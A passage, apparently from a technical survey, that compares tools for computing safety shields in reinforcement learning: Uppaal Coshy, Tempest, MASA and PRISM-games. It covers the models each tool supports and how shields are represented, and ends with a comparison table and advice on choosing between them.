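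The other is *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which computes shields for systems that combine continuous movement, sudden changes and chance. Tempest can handle such systems only if the user first divides them into finitely many states. The shields work directly with the learning algorithms in UPPAAL Stratego, a tool for finding good strategies in these systems. *Uppaal Coshy* also stores a shield as a compact decision tree that allows exactly the same actions as the original shield, whereas Tempest's table has a line for every state.

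PRISM-games solves the same turn-based games as Tempest and can also calculate trade-offs between several goals. But Pranger and Könighofer note that it has no built-in way to export sets of allowed actions. This is a limitation of the software rather than the theory, since Dräger and colleagues added multi-strategies to it for their experiments.

| Tool | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tempest with tempestpy | MDPs and turn-based stochastic games | shield that limits the risk of each action |
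| MASA | MDPs with known safety-relevant probabilities | shield that limits the risk of a whole run |
| *Uppaal Coshy* with UPPAAL Stratego | continuous systems with sudden changes and chance | compact shield for use during learning |
| PRISM-games | stochastic games | usually a single strategy |

Tempest is the natural choice among these tools for a finite game with an opponent and a limit on the risk of each action. MASA fits better if the opponent's behaviour is random with known probabilities and the limit applies to the whole run, because the user doesn't have to build counters into the model.
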